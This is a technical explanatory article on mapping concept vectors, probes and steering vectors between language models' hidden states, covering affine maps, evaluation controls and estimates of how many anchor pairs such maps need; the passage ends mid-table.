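# Decoding concepts across language models: what is needed beyond linear maps fitted on a few dozen anchors

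## Concepts, hidden states and the task of decoding across models

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them to predict the next piece of text. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. Most of their tools work on one model at a time: a direction that represents "bread", a detector that separates true statements from false ones, a dictionary of labelled features. Decoding concepts across models means using tools built for one model to read another model's internal numbers, with a map between the two number spaces.

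Decoding concepts across models could save labelling work, which is slow. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) proposes labelling features once, in a "Concept Atlas", and then connecting each new model to it. A simple map that works would also be some evidence that separately trained models organise the world alike (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the best-known claim that they do). The simplest method is to show both models the same few dozen words, fit a linear map on the resulting pairs of hidden states, and use it for every other concept. This works only if so few pairs are enough to determine a map that also holds for concepts outside them.

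### Hidden states and concept vectors

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block works on the token by itself, and both add their output to the vector. The *hidden state*, or activation, at a given layer and token is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all blocks up to and including that layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studies models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, whose hidden states each have several thousand entries. A sentence of twenty tokens in a model of 32 layers has 640 hidden states, one for each token after each layer, so any claim about "the" representation of a concept depends on which one the researcher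 reads.

Most work in this area assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. A *concept vector* is an estimate of that direction. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) doubt the strongest form of the assumption, that every feature is a direction, but say there is considerable evidence for weaker forms.

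A common method for computing concept vectors comes from Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He gave a model the prompt "Tell me about {word}.", with the word in lower case, and recorded the hidden state at the colon just before the reply. He did the same for 100 baseline words, such as "desks" and "justice", and averaged their hidden states. The concept vector for "bread" is the hidden state for "bread" minus that average. Lindsey made 50 such vectors and found that adding one to a model's hidden states strongly enough shifted its responses towards the word.

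Subtracting the baseline mean matters because hidden states do not centre on zero. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes each hidden state as a component common to all words plus a component specific to the word, and the baseline mean estimates the common part. Without the subtraction, the hidden states for "bread" and "justice" would look alike simply because both came from the same position in the same prompt.

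The details of the procedure vary between papers. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* keeps the 100-word baseline but reads the state at the tokens of the word itself, because in early layers the information has not yet moved to later positions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) follows Lindsey's method on open-weight models with 500 concepts, working mainly at layer 37 of the 62 in Gemma3-27B. For a property that whole texts either have or lack, Sadeghi and Becker take the mean state over texts with the property minus the mean over texts without it, using, for instance, positive and negative Yelp reviews. None of these procedures guarantees a vector that represents only the intended concept. Lindsey cautions that his vectors may carry other meanings, and a map between models will transfer those too.

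### Why the coordinates of two models do not match

Suppose that the recipe has produced a "bread" vector in each of two models. Comparing them entry by entry is useless, and sometimes impossible.

The models may differ in width, the number of entries in a hidden state, in which case the dot product between their hidden states is undefined. Even when the widths match, nothing in training ties the 17th entry in one model to the 17th entry in another. The basis, or choice of axes, is largely an accident of training. Two networks can also compute the same function with different hidden states. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares networks with "teleported" copies that compute exactly the same function, using CKA, a score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. The copies scored 0.90–0.94, where 1 means identical arrangements, so they arranged the inputs differently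 while producing the same outputs.

Hidden states also differ in scale between models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker chose, their norm was about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, about 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

Decoding across models also requires matching states in one model to states in the other. Models with different tokenizers split the same sentence at different places, so the fifth token in one has no natural counterpart in the other. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing models from one family that share a tokenizer. Sadeghi and Becker worked across families and read only the last token of each text, by which point both models have processed the same words. Lindsey's method also avoids the problem, since it yields one state per word however many tokens the word takes up.

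Researchers must also choose which layer to use in each model. Sadeghi and Becker fixed a relative depth of about 0.44 in advance, which gave layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in one model and searched the other for the layer whose states correlated best with it. This paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium. Searching makes later evaluation less reliable, because the researcher has already used the data to pick a favourable layer.

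### The task and its four goals

The source model, A, supplies the hidden state, and the target model, B, supplies the tools for reading it. A researcher starts with some *anchors*, which are inputs or words whose representations in both models are known to correspond, usually because both models received the same text. The researcher uses the anchors to fit a map from A's space to B's. The decoding method then receives a hidden state or concept vector from A without its meaning, and must name the concept using only the map and B's tools, which may be a set of labelled concept vectors, a probe or a trained decoder that produces text.

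People use "decoding" here for at least four different goals, and often cite a result on one as if it applied to the others.

*Naming from a list* is the least demanding task. B has labelled vectors for, say, fifty words, and the mapped vector gets the label of its nearest neighbour, so a random guess is right one time in fifty. Lindsey used a related format with ten words, in which a second model matched the first model's answer to either the injected concept or one of nine decoys, so chance was 10%. But the correct candidate only has to be closer to the mapped vector than the others are. A mapped vector with a cosine of 0.2 to the correct label's vector and 0.1 to all the rest counts as a full success, although it points almost entirely in other directions.

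*Scoring with a probe* involves one property and many inputs. A probe is a linear function that gives each hidden state a number, and it is evaluated by whether states with the property get higher numbers than states without it. This task doesn't use a list of alternatives.

*Steering* means adding the mapped vector to B's hidden states and checking whether B's output changes as intended. Chen and colleagues, for example, took vectors that switch the language of one Gemma-2 model's responses and transferred them to another Gemma-2 model. Sadeghi and Becker found that, even within a single model, the best direction for probing a concept is not the best one for steering it, so a mapped vector that reads a concept well in B may not steer B well.

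*Describing in free text* means naming the concept without a list of options, so there is no simple chance rate and somebody, usually another language model, has to judge the answer. The result also depends on both the quality of the vector and the model's readiness to report on it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* separates the two with a "forced identification" test, in which the experimenters write the opening of the reply, saying that the model has noticed an injected thought, and the model only fills in what the thought is about. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma3-27B, without changing the injection procedure, the rate at which the model reported an injected vector rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A mapped vector may therefore be good even if the target model does not report it.

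### Moving states, displacements and probes

The standard map is affine. It predicts y, a hidden state of B, as Mx + b, where x is A's hidden state on the same text, M is a matrix and b is a constant offset. Sadeghi and Becker estimate M and b by ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on large coefficients. The map acts differently on different kinds of object.

A *state* goes to Mx + b, by definition.

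A *displacement* d is a difference between two states, and concept vectors and steering vectors are both of this kind. Adding d to x moves the prediction from Mx + b to M(x + d) + b. The difference between the two is Md. The offset has cancelled, so a displacement travels by the matrix alone. (Subtracting the baseline mean in both models has the same effect, provided that the baseline words are the same.)

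A *probe* w is a rule for turning states into numbers, not a state itself. Applying A's probe to a state y of B therefore requires a reverse map that takes y back to a state of A, x ≈ Ny + c. The score is then w·x ≈ w·(Ny + c) = (Nᵀw)·y + w·c, so the probe for B is Nᵀw. The constant w·c shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

A small example shows why the distinction is worth the trouble. Let both models have two-dimensional states, and let the true relation be

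y₁ = x₁ + 3 and y₂ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.

In A, the first coordinate holds the concept and the second holds something irrelevant, so (1, 0) is both the displacement that adds one unit of the concept and the probe that reads it. Solving for x gives the reverse map, x₁ = y₁ − 3 and x₂ = −2y₁ + y₂ + 7.

| Object | In A | Rule | In B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with little of the concept | (1, 3) | Mx + b | (4, 4) |
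| State with more of it | (2, 0) | Mx + b | (5, 3) |
| Displacement | (1, 0) | Md | (1, 2) |
| Probe | (1, 0) | Nᵀw | (1, 0) |

The pair (1, 0) becomes a different vector in B depending on whether it is a probe or a displacement. With the correct rule, the probe gives the two states scores of 4 and 5 in B, which is the right order, and subtracting the constant 3 recovers A's scores of 1 and 2. Applying the displacement rule to the probe instead turns it into (1, 2) and changes the scores to 12 and 11, reversing the order because the irrelevant coordinate now affects them. Adding the offset to the displacement is also a mistake, because it gives (4, 1), which points about 49 degrees away from the correct (1, 2).

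The same failure occurs in real models. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment from LLaMA and Qwen to Gemma. The transferred probes kept 86–91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes under the probe rule, but 10%, 10%, 17% and −10% under the displacement rule. When the target was not Gemma, using the wrong rule reduced performance far less, so a researcher who tested only those pairs could easily miss the error. The two rules are identical if the map is a pure rotation, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse.

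In practice N is fitted separately, with the two models swapped, because M has no inverse when the widths differ. Chen and colleagues train the two maps together and penalize any difference between a hidden state and the result of mapping it from A to B and back. They also transfer sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. Transferring an SAE from A to B requires both maps. Its encoder detects features, so it is transferred like a set of probes, using the map from B to A. Its decoder writes each feature back as a direction, so it is transferred like a set of displacements, using the map from A to B.

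### Measures

*Top-1 retrieval* is the measure for naming from a list. It is the share of test items whose mapped vector is closer to the correct candidate than to any other. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how long the list is and roughly how similar the candidates are to one another.

*Cosine* is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it runs from −1 to 1 and ignores scale. Mapped concept vectors can have cosines far from zero even when they are unrelated, although people tend to assume otherwise in spaces of several thousand dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker computed mean differences in the source model after randomly permuting the labels, mapped them into the target model, and compared them with the target's mean differences under the true labels. The 95th percentile of these cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 in ten of their twelve cases,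 depending on the models and the concept. A cosine of 0.6 could therefore be a strong result in one case but within the range expected by chance in another.

*Explained variance*, or R², measures how well the map predicts B's states. It is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the squared spread of B's states around their mean. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the map does no better than always predicting the mean. R² depends heavily on the test text. Sadeghi and Becker's maps, fitted on Wikipedia sentences, reached 0.48–0.70 on new Wikipedia sentences and 0.13–0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

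Researchers usually evaluate probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The *steering effect* is the change in a measure of behaviour caused by adding the vector. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker used the log-odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Adding a vector more strongly nearly always increases both the steering effect and the side effects, so they compared vectors at a fixed side effect, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between next-token predictions with and without the vector on neutral sentences. Studies that report steering effects without fixing the level of side effects are hard to compare.

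### Controls

Every one of these measures has a floor and a ceiling, and the floor is often not where one would expect it.

The first control is *shuffled pairs*, which matches each state of A with the state of B for a different input and runs the same procedure. Any score that remains is not due to correspondence between the paired states. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* applied this control to several similarity scores, and five of them did not fall to zero. One of the five, Bures similarity, was still 0.264–0.294 on mismatched pairs.

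States can also be shuffled after the mapping. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) gave the receiving model translated states from other prompts, to test whether a state's content mattered or only its general character as a translated vector. Thirteen of the 396 prompts had no other prompt of the same length to swap with and kept their own states, so the researchers repeated the test on the remaining 383. They also injected random vectors with the same norm as the receiver's states. Accuracy with these fell to zero, which rules out that any vector of the right norm would work.

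An *untrained network* with random weights shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the input alone. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) ran this control on Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. A test of whether related words cluster together gave no significant result in any of 20 runs on the untrained models, as it should. But two alignment scores, CKA and a Procrustes score based on the best rotation between two spaces, were higher for the untrained models than for the trained ones at the middle layers. The paper attributes this to a few dimensions with very large values, which dominate such scores more in trained models. The full comparison covered only one pair of models, so it is unclear how common this inversion is, but a high alignment score reported without an untrained baseline deserves suspicion.

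The *ceiling* is the target model's own vector or probe, made from its own data. If the target's own probe for a concept is poor, we can learn little about the map from a poor transferred probe. Chen and colleagues plot a probe trained directly on the larger model as the best attainable result. Sadeghi and Becker divide the transferred probe's AUROC by the target's own, after subtracting 0.5 from both. This ratio can make transfer look better than it is. When the target's own AUROC is 0.96–0.98, a transferred probe that has lost a third of its separation between the classes still keeps about 85% of the above-chance score.

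The last control is the choice of test concepts. A *held-out concept* is one that played no part in fitting the map and is not a near-variant of one that did. Splitting a word list at random does not ensure this. Lindsey's 100 baseline words include both "Marble" and "Marbles" and list "Butterflies" twice, which was harmless for their original purpose. His concept word "Snow" also closely resembles the baseline word "Snowflakes". A map fitted on one member of such a pair and tested on the other would get credit for a concept it had, in effect, already been fitted on. A workable rule is that no test word may share a stem with a fitted word. This is a minimum, since it still allows fitting on "Oceans" and testing on "Rivers". A stricter test leaves whole categories out of the fitting, and Lindsey's separate lists of countries, famous people, verbs, and concrete and abstract nouns would suit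 it.

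## What a few dozen anchors can and cannot determine

Suppose a researcher has 50 anchor words and two models whose hidden states each have 4,096 entries. A matrix that maps the first model's hidden states to the second's has about 16.8 million entries, too many for 50 pairs of hidden states to determine. The researcher needs most of the matrix to predict the second model's hidden states, but only a small part of it to pick the right name from a short list.

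### The map that least squares chooses

Let X be a matrix whose row xᵢ is A's hidden state for anchor i, minus the mean of A's states over the anchors. Let Y be the corresponding matrix for B, with rows yᵢ. Least squares fits a matrix M by minimising the total squared distance between Mxᵢ and yᵢ over the anchors. M has 4,096² = 16,777,216 unknown entries. Each anchor gives one equation for each entry of yᵢ, so 50 anchors give 204,800 equations, about 1.2% of the number of unknowns.

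With more unknowns than equations, infinitely many matrices fit the anchors perfectly. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that gradient descent from a suitable starting point converges to the one with the smallest coefficients. This *minimum-norm solution* has a closed form,

M = Yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺X,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. Reading the formula from right to left shows what happens to a new state x (again minus the mean). Xx lists the dot products of x with the anchors in A. The middle factor corrects for the anchors' similarity to one another and leaves one weight per anchor. Yᵀ then adds up the anchors' states in B with those weights. The output is therefore always a mixture of the 50 states of B that the researcher supplied.

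In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, y₁ = x₁ + 3 and y₂ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. Suppose the only anchors are (1, 3) and (2, 3), whose partners in B are (4, 4) and (5, 6). The anchors differ only in the first coordinate, so they establish that a step of (1, 0) in A becomes (1, 2) in B, but not what a change in the second coordinate does. The minimum-norm solution sets the second column of M to zero, so it sends the new state (1, 5) to (4, 4) instead of the correct (4, 6).

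In 4,096 dimensions the same thing happens on a larger scale. Fifty states are almost always linearly independent there, so the minimum-norm map reproduces all 50 pairs exactly, and it would do so even if the researcher had shuffled the rows of Y. A perfect fit on a few dozen anchors is therefore no evidence that the map is right, and only tests on held-out concepts can provide some.

### How much of a new vector gets through

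Since Mx depends on x only through its dot products with the anchors, any part of x at right angles to all of them is lost. The rank of M, the number of independent directions it can carry, is therefore at most the number of anchors. Subtracting the mean lowers this limit by one, so 50 anchors give at most 49 directions. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, give the same limit for the rotations they fit between models. Their rank is at most the number of fitting words minus one, or the width of the narrower model if that is smaller.

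A vector with a random direction has on average 49/4,096, or 1.2%, of its squared length inside the anchors' span, which corresponds to 11% of its length. Even if B were an exact rotated copy of A and there were no noise, the mapped vector would have a cosine of only about 0.11 with the correct one. The loss gets worse in wider models. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes how the span of a fixed number of samples takes up a smaller share of the space as the width grows, which increases the systematic error of the minimum-norm solution.

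A few directions usually account for much of the variance in hidden states. This is more favourable than an even (isotropic) spread over all directions, which is the worst case. Suppose the i-th strongest direction has variance proportional to 1/i. The 1/i terms sum to 8.90 over all 4,096 directions and to 4.48 over the first 49, so any 49 directions keep at most about 50% of the variance.

Real anchors will do worse than that, because their span is not perfectly chosen. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give a way to estimate by how much. They study kernel ridge regression, which includes linear maps as a special case, and define the *learnability* of a target function as its overlap with the fitted function. They prove that learnability, summed over any complete set of orthogonal targets, cannot exceed the number of training samples. (The theorem also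 covers nonlinear kernels, so a kernel method fitted on 50 anchors faces the same budget.) They then estimate how the budget divides among directions. A direction with variance λᵢ receives the share

λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where, without a penalty, the constant κ is such that the shares add up to the number of samples. This second result is not rigorous, but experiments support it.

For variances of 1/i and 49 usable anchors, κ is about 0.126. The fitted map then recovers 89% of the strongest direction, half of the eighth, 14% of the 49th and less than 1% of the thousandth. Only about 15 of the 49 units of learnability go to the 49 strongest directions, and the other 34 are spread across the weaker ones. The map therefore recovers about 30% of a new state's variance, not 50%. Recovering half would take about 215 anchors, and recovering 90% would take about 2,500.

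These figures depend heavily on how fast the variances fall. If the variances fell as 1/i², the same 49 anchors would keep about 97%. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law for token embeddings from the power law of token frequencies, and models it with an exponent above 1. This makes 1/i slightly pessimistic for embeddings, though later layers may differ.

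The number of directions a model uses also depends on how they are counted. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) compares two measures. The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², mostly reflects the strongest directions, while the entropy rank also counts the weak ones. If the variances λᵢ are 1/i in 4,096 dimensions, the participation ratio is 48 and the entropy rank is 431. Jha and Reagen trained LLaMA-style models of 70 to 250 million parameters with feed-forward blocks of different widths. The entropy rank grew almost in proportion to the width, with exponents of about 0.87 to 1.07, but the participation ratio grew more slowly, with exponents of about 0.4 to 0.6. They measured activations inside the feed-forward blocks, not hidden states, so the result is only suggestive here. If hidden states behave the same way, a wider model needs few extra anchors for its dominant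 directions and many for the rest.

Retained variance can also overstate how much concept-specific information a map preserves. The highest-variance directions may represent register or word frequency, which many concepts share, while the features that separate "bread" from "cake" may have low variance. A map could then keep 97% of the variance and still lose the distinction between the two. The span argument does not establish how much concept-specific information lies in the low-variance directions, so that has to be measured.

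Choosing anchors that vary along the property of interest is a legitimate way around this limit. If half the anchors are positive reviews and half are negative, their span will include much of the sentiment direction, and a sentiment probe may transfer well through a map fitted on 50 pairs. But sentiment then no longer counts as a held-out concept, because the anchors used to fit the map were chosen to vary in it.

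### Why naming needs fewer anchors

The calculation below estimates how many anchors are needed for the correct candidate on a list to be nearest to the mapped vector. It is plain arithmetic in an idealised model, not a published result.

We assume that the vectors in both models are isotropic and have length about 1. We also assume that, after the rotation that best aligns A's vectors with B's, each pair has cosine r and the remaining difference within a pair is random. The researcher does not know this rotation and has n anchors, far fewer than d.

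The calculation is easiest with a heavily penalised map. Ridge regression replaces the formula for M with

M = Yᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹X.

The penalty λ adds no information, and the map still ignores everything outside the anchors' span. As Murphy and Brostow point out, for very large λ the map becomes YᵀX up to a constant factor, which does not affect which candidate scores highest. The score of a candidate c for a new vector x is then

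c·(YᵀXx) = Σ (c·yᵢ)(x·xᵢ).

Each anchor contributes the product of two similarities, one between the candidate and the anchor in B and the other between the new vector and the anchor in A.

For a *wrong candidate*, the two similarities are unrelated. Each has mean 0 and variance 1/d, so their product has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/d. The sum of these products over n anchors has standard deviation √n/d.

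For the *correct candidate*, the two similarities are correlated. After the best rotation, the candidate and the anchor in B each include r times their partner in A, so c·yᵢ includes r² times x·xᵢ. The product of the two similarities has mean r²/d, and the sum of these products over the n anchors has mean nr²/d.

Dividing the second result by the first gives the distance between the correct candidate and the crowd of wrong ones, in standard deviations:

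(nr²/d) / (√n/d) = r²√n.

The width d cancels out. With r = 0.5 and 50 anchors, the distance is 0.25 × 7.07 ≈ 1.8. The correct candidate ranks first only if it scores higher than every wrong one. The largest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so in a list of 20 the correct candidate ranks first slightly less than half the time, compared with 5% by chance.

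For a list of 1,000, the expected maximum is 3.24, and 50 anchors give a top-1 retrieval of about 9%, some 90 times the chance rate. Setting r²√n equal to 3.24 with r = 0.5 gives n = (3.24/0.25)², so about even odds require roughly 170 anchors. This is only about three times as many anchors for a list fifty times as long. Agreement between the models matters much more, because n is proportional to 1/r⁴. At r = 0.3, about even odds on the same list require about 1,300 anchors.

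Two checks support the formula. The first restores a term that the short derivation dropped, which divides the distance by √(1 + r²n/d). This is a correction of 1.4% for 1,300 anchors at r = 0.3. With unlimited anchors, the corrected distance tends to r√d, exactly what the true rotation would achieve. The second check uses cosines. With 50 anchors and r = 0.5, the mapped vector's expected cosine with the correct candidate is r²√(n/d), or 0.028. Cosines between random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.016, so the expected cosine is 1.8 standard deviations above zero, as the formula predicts.

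A cosine of only 0.03 is therefore enough to pick the right name from 20 about half the time.

### Where the naming estimate breaks down

The calculation depends most on the assumption of isotropy. If the variances instead fall as 1/i in both models, a few strong directions dominate every dot product, and wrong candidates score high just because they share those directions. With r = 0.5, the distance for 50 anchors then drops from 1.8 to 0.7, and adding more anchors never raises it above 0.8.

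The usual remedy is *whitening*, which rescales the directions so that all have equal variance. Murphy and Brostow whiten each model with its own covariance and find that this closes most of the gap between a rotation and their best linear map. Whitening uses no anchors, because a researcher can estimate a covariance from ordinary text without pairs. But it also amplifies the weak directions, and if the two models agree less in those, r will be lower in the whitened space than in the original.

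Real lists also contain related words, which are harder to tell apart. In the idealised model with 50 anchors at r = 0.5, the correct candidate scores higher than an unrelated word about 89% of the time, but higher than a related word whose vector has cosine 0.8 with the correct one only about 71% of the time. Reaching 89% for the related word takes five times as many anchors. A list of 20 animals is therefore a harder test than 20 assorted nouns, even though chance accuracy is 5% for both.

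The 50 anchors also cannot determine r, because so few vectors can be rotated onto almost anything. Errors in the concept vectors lower r, and *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* gives an idea of how large those errors are.

This 2026 paper computes mean-difference vectors for 28 languages from 100 to 1,000 sentences each. For the worst language in each model, the cosine between the 100-sentence and 1,000-sentence vectors was about 0.86 to 0.96. The larger sample includes the smaller, which raises these cosines. If the vectors in both models had a cosine of 0.86 with their true directions and the errors were independent, r would be multiplied by 0.74 and the number of anchors needed would more than triple. Using the same sentences in both models should reduce this effect, because some of the errors would then be shared.

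### Noise and the peak at n = d

Collecting more anchors widens the span, but it can also increase the error that the minimum-norm map picks up from *noise*, the part of B's states that no linear function of A's states can predict. If the noise has variance σ², it adds σ²n/(d − n) to the error in the isotropic case. With 50 anchors this is only 0.012σ², and nearly all the error comes from the missing directions. With 4,000 anchors it is 42σ².

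*Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) proves that test error peaks when the number of features, d, is close to the number of samples, n, and falls again past that point. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, traces the peak to the smallest singular value of the data matrix. When n is close to d, the anchors barely vary in some directions, and the fit divides by that tiny variation, which magnifies any noise there. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) shows that under some assumptions the peak instead occurs where samples outnumber features.

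Beyond the peak, least squares has a unique solution and the noise averages out, though slowly. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) gives the textbook bound of σ²d/n on the extra error, averaged over the inputs used for fitting. The error is larger on new inputs, for which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives σ²γ/(1 − γ) in the isotropic case, where γ = d/n. At a width of d = 4,096, this is about 10σ² with n = 4,500 pairs and σ² with 8,192. Reducing it to a tenth of σ² takes about 45,000 pairs.

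At r = 0.5, even a perfect linear map between the models explains only 25% of the variance of B's states, and unpenalised least squares needs more than 16,384 pairs to beat predicting the mean. More anchors don't always improve naming either. With 4,000 anchors and no penalty, the correct candidate stands 2.8 standard deviations above the rest, compared with 3.2 for 170 anchors. A heavy penalty raises the figure for 4,000 anchors to 14.

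A ridge penalty is therefore nearly essential in this range. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) finds that a small penalty removes the peak on both synthetic and real data. For isotropic features, Hastie and colleagues show that a well-tuned penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of width to sample size, and that leave-one-out cross-validation finds the right strength. They also show, however, that the best penalty can be close to zero when the signal lies along the strongest directions.

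Even with a well-tuned penalty, a map can be much better at naming than at predicting B's states. The formulas of Simon and colleagues imply that a map fitted on 4,096 pairs at r = 0.5 with the best penalty explains about 5% of the variance of B's states, out of a possible 25%. In the idealised model, the same number of pairs would make naming from a list of 1,000 almost error-free.

### Effective dimension and low-rank maps

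Ridge regression works because it effectively fits fewer than d directions. It multiplies the fitted map's component along direction i by λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), where κ now depends on the penalty as well as the sample. This leaves directions with variance far above κ almost unchanged and nearly removes those with variance far below it. The sum of these factors is the *effective dimension* of the fit. It replaces d in rough estimates of the error due to noise, so the extra error is about σ² times the effective dimension divided by n.

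If the i-th of 4,096 directions has variance 1/i, the effective dimension is about 8 for κ = 1, 60 for κ = 0.1 and 373 for κ = 0.01. A map with an effective dimension of 60, fitted on 1,000 pairs, adds noise of only about 6% of σ², even though there are far fewer pairs than directions. But it learns only half of the tenth direction and 9% of the hundredth. A researcher who tunes the penalty to minimize overall prediction error therefore gives up on recovering concepts in the low-variance directions, perhaps without noticing.

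Even if we assume that the true map has low rank, 50 anchors do not determine it. A rank-10 matrix between two spaces of width 4,096 has 81,820 free parameters, and 50 anchors supply 204,800 equations. But most of those equations are redundant, because the 50 outputs all lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace of B. The anchors identify that subspace but not which ten directions in A feed into it, because each of those directions can change freely outside the anchors' span without affecting any anchor.

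Low rank helps only if the researcher knows the relevant directions in A beforehand. Finding them does not require pairs, because running ordinary text through A alone gives its principal components. If the concepts of interest lie within the first 40 components, 41 suitable anchors determine the map on that subspace when there is no noise. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) gives some reason to think that small subspaces can be estimated from little data. It estimates a language-sensitive subspace within LLaMA-2-7B from groups of parallel sentences, and 100 groups worked about as well as 2,000. That experiment used a single model and did not map it to another. Whether held-out concepts lie in such a subspace remains an open question.

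### Why a thousand tokens are not a thousand anchors

Fifty texts of 20 tokens each provide 1,000 pairs of hidden states, one per token, that are not independent samples, because tokens in one text share a topic and a style, and attention copies information from earlier tokens into later ones. The standard correction for clustered data divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tokens per text and ρ is the correlation between states in the same text. If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 states are equivalent to about 149 independent ones, and making the 50 texts longer could not raise that number above 167.

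The correction strictly applies to averages, so it is only a guide for a fitted map. The 1,000 states may well span 1,000 directions, which would remove the hard limit on rank, but many of those directions will represent small variations on the same 50 contents. I found no measured value of ρ for this purpose.

 

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) defines two statistics that would help to check a dataset: the share of covariance between token positions that lies within four positions of the diagonal, and an effective rank that falls when a few patterns dominate the covariance. Whatever their values, each text should go entirely into either the fitting data or the test data. Splitting by token puts neighbouring states in both sets and makes the map look better than it is.

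### Anchors needed for each goal

The estimates below assume independent anchors and a width of 4,096 in both models. The naming rows also assume whitened vectors and unrelated candidates, so they are closer to minimums than to forecasts. The last row is a measurement from *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), in which the test loss of a map from Olmo-3-7B to Llama-3-8B fell quickly between 100 and 1,000 pairs and then levelled off.

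| Goal | Assumptions | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Name a concept from 20 candidates, right about half the time | Isotropic, r = 0.5 | 50 |
| Name a concept from 1,000 candidates, right about half the time | Isotropic, r = 0.5 | 170 |
| The same, right nine times in ten | Isotropic, r = 0.5 | 340 |
| The same, right about half the time | Isotropic, r = 0.3 | 1,300 |
| Keep half of a new state's variance | Variances fall as 1/i, no noise | 215 |
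| Keep 90% of it | Variances fall as 1/i, no noise | 2,500 |
| Keep 90% of it | Isotropic, no noise | 3,700 |
| Determine every entry of the map | No noise | 4,097 |
| Reach half the best possible cosine with B's own vector | Isotropic, r = 0.5, heavy penalty | 5,500 |
| Limit the error from noise to a tenth of σ² | Isotropic, no penalty | 45,000 |
| Reach the point where test loss levels off | Measured in *Ventriloquist LLMs* | About 1,000 |

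## Regression on thousands to millions of paired states

Fifty anchor words leave most of a map between two models undetermined. Pairs of hidden states are easy to collect from any text that both models can read, so researchers can fit the map on millions of tokens instead of a word list. Several groups have done this since 2025. Their maps transfer some probes and steering vectors between models with almost no loss but fail completely on others, depending largely on how closely the fitting text resembles the test data.

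### From shared text to a fitted map

The researcher runs both models on the same text and saves the hidden states at one layer of each. For states with 4,096 entries, 1.5 million tokens take up about 12 gigabytes per model. The states don't all have to be in memory at once to fit a map by least squares, because the solution depends only on running sums of products between entries, which fit in 4,096 by 4,096 matrices however long the text is.

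Next, the researcher matches the tokens. If the models share a tokenizer, the tenth token of one pairs with the tenth token of the other. For models with different tokenizers, *Ventriloquist LLMs* pairs each token of one model with the token of the other that ends at the same character of the text or, if there is none, with the first that ends later.

Suppose model A splits "The toaster hummed" into "The", " toaster" and " hummed", which end at characters 3, 11 and 18. Model B splits it into "The", " to", "aster", " hum" and "med", which end at 3, 6, 11, 15 and 18. Going through A's tokens gives three pairs with identical endings. Going through B's tokens gives five pairs, but two are uneven. For example, B's " to" pairs with A's " toaster", so A's state covers five more characters than B's. A map fitted on many such pairs partly learns to predict the missing letters or ignore the extra ones.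 Keeping only pairs with identical endings avoids this but discards some data.

Another option is to keep only the final token of each text, as in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) and *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). This gives clean pairs, but only one per text.

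The exact choice of layers does not seem critical, at least for steering. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, paired layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, although they recommend pairing layers at a similar relative depth. Chen and colleagues searched the 9B model for the best match to the same 2B layer and chose layer 33, about three-quarters of the way up. Both groups transferred some steering vectors successfully.

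Centring means subtracting each model's mean state before the fit, which has the same effect as including an offset. The papers treat the offset inconsistently. Huang and colleagues fit a matrix without one, so the matrix has to reproduce the target's mean state as well as the differences between states. Bello and colleagues fit an offset, but their formula also adds it to the mapped steering vector, where it should cancel. Chen and colleagues leave it out when mapping steering vectors.

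| Study | Models | Fitting text | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama and Qwen2, across and within families | Texts about a single concept | One per text |
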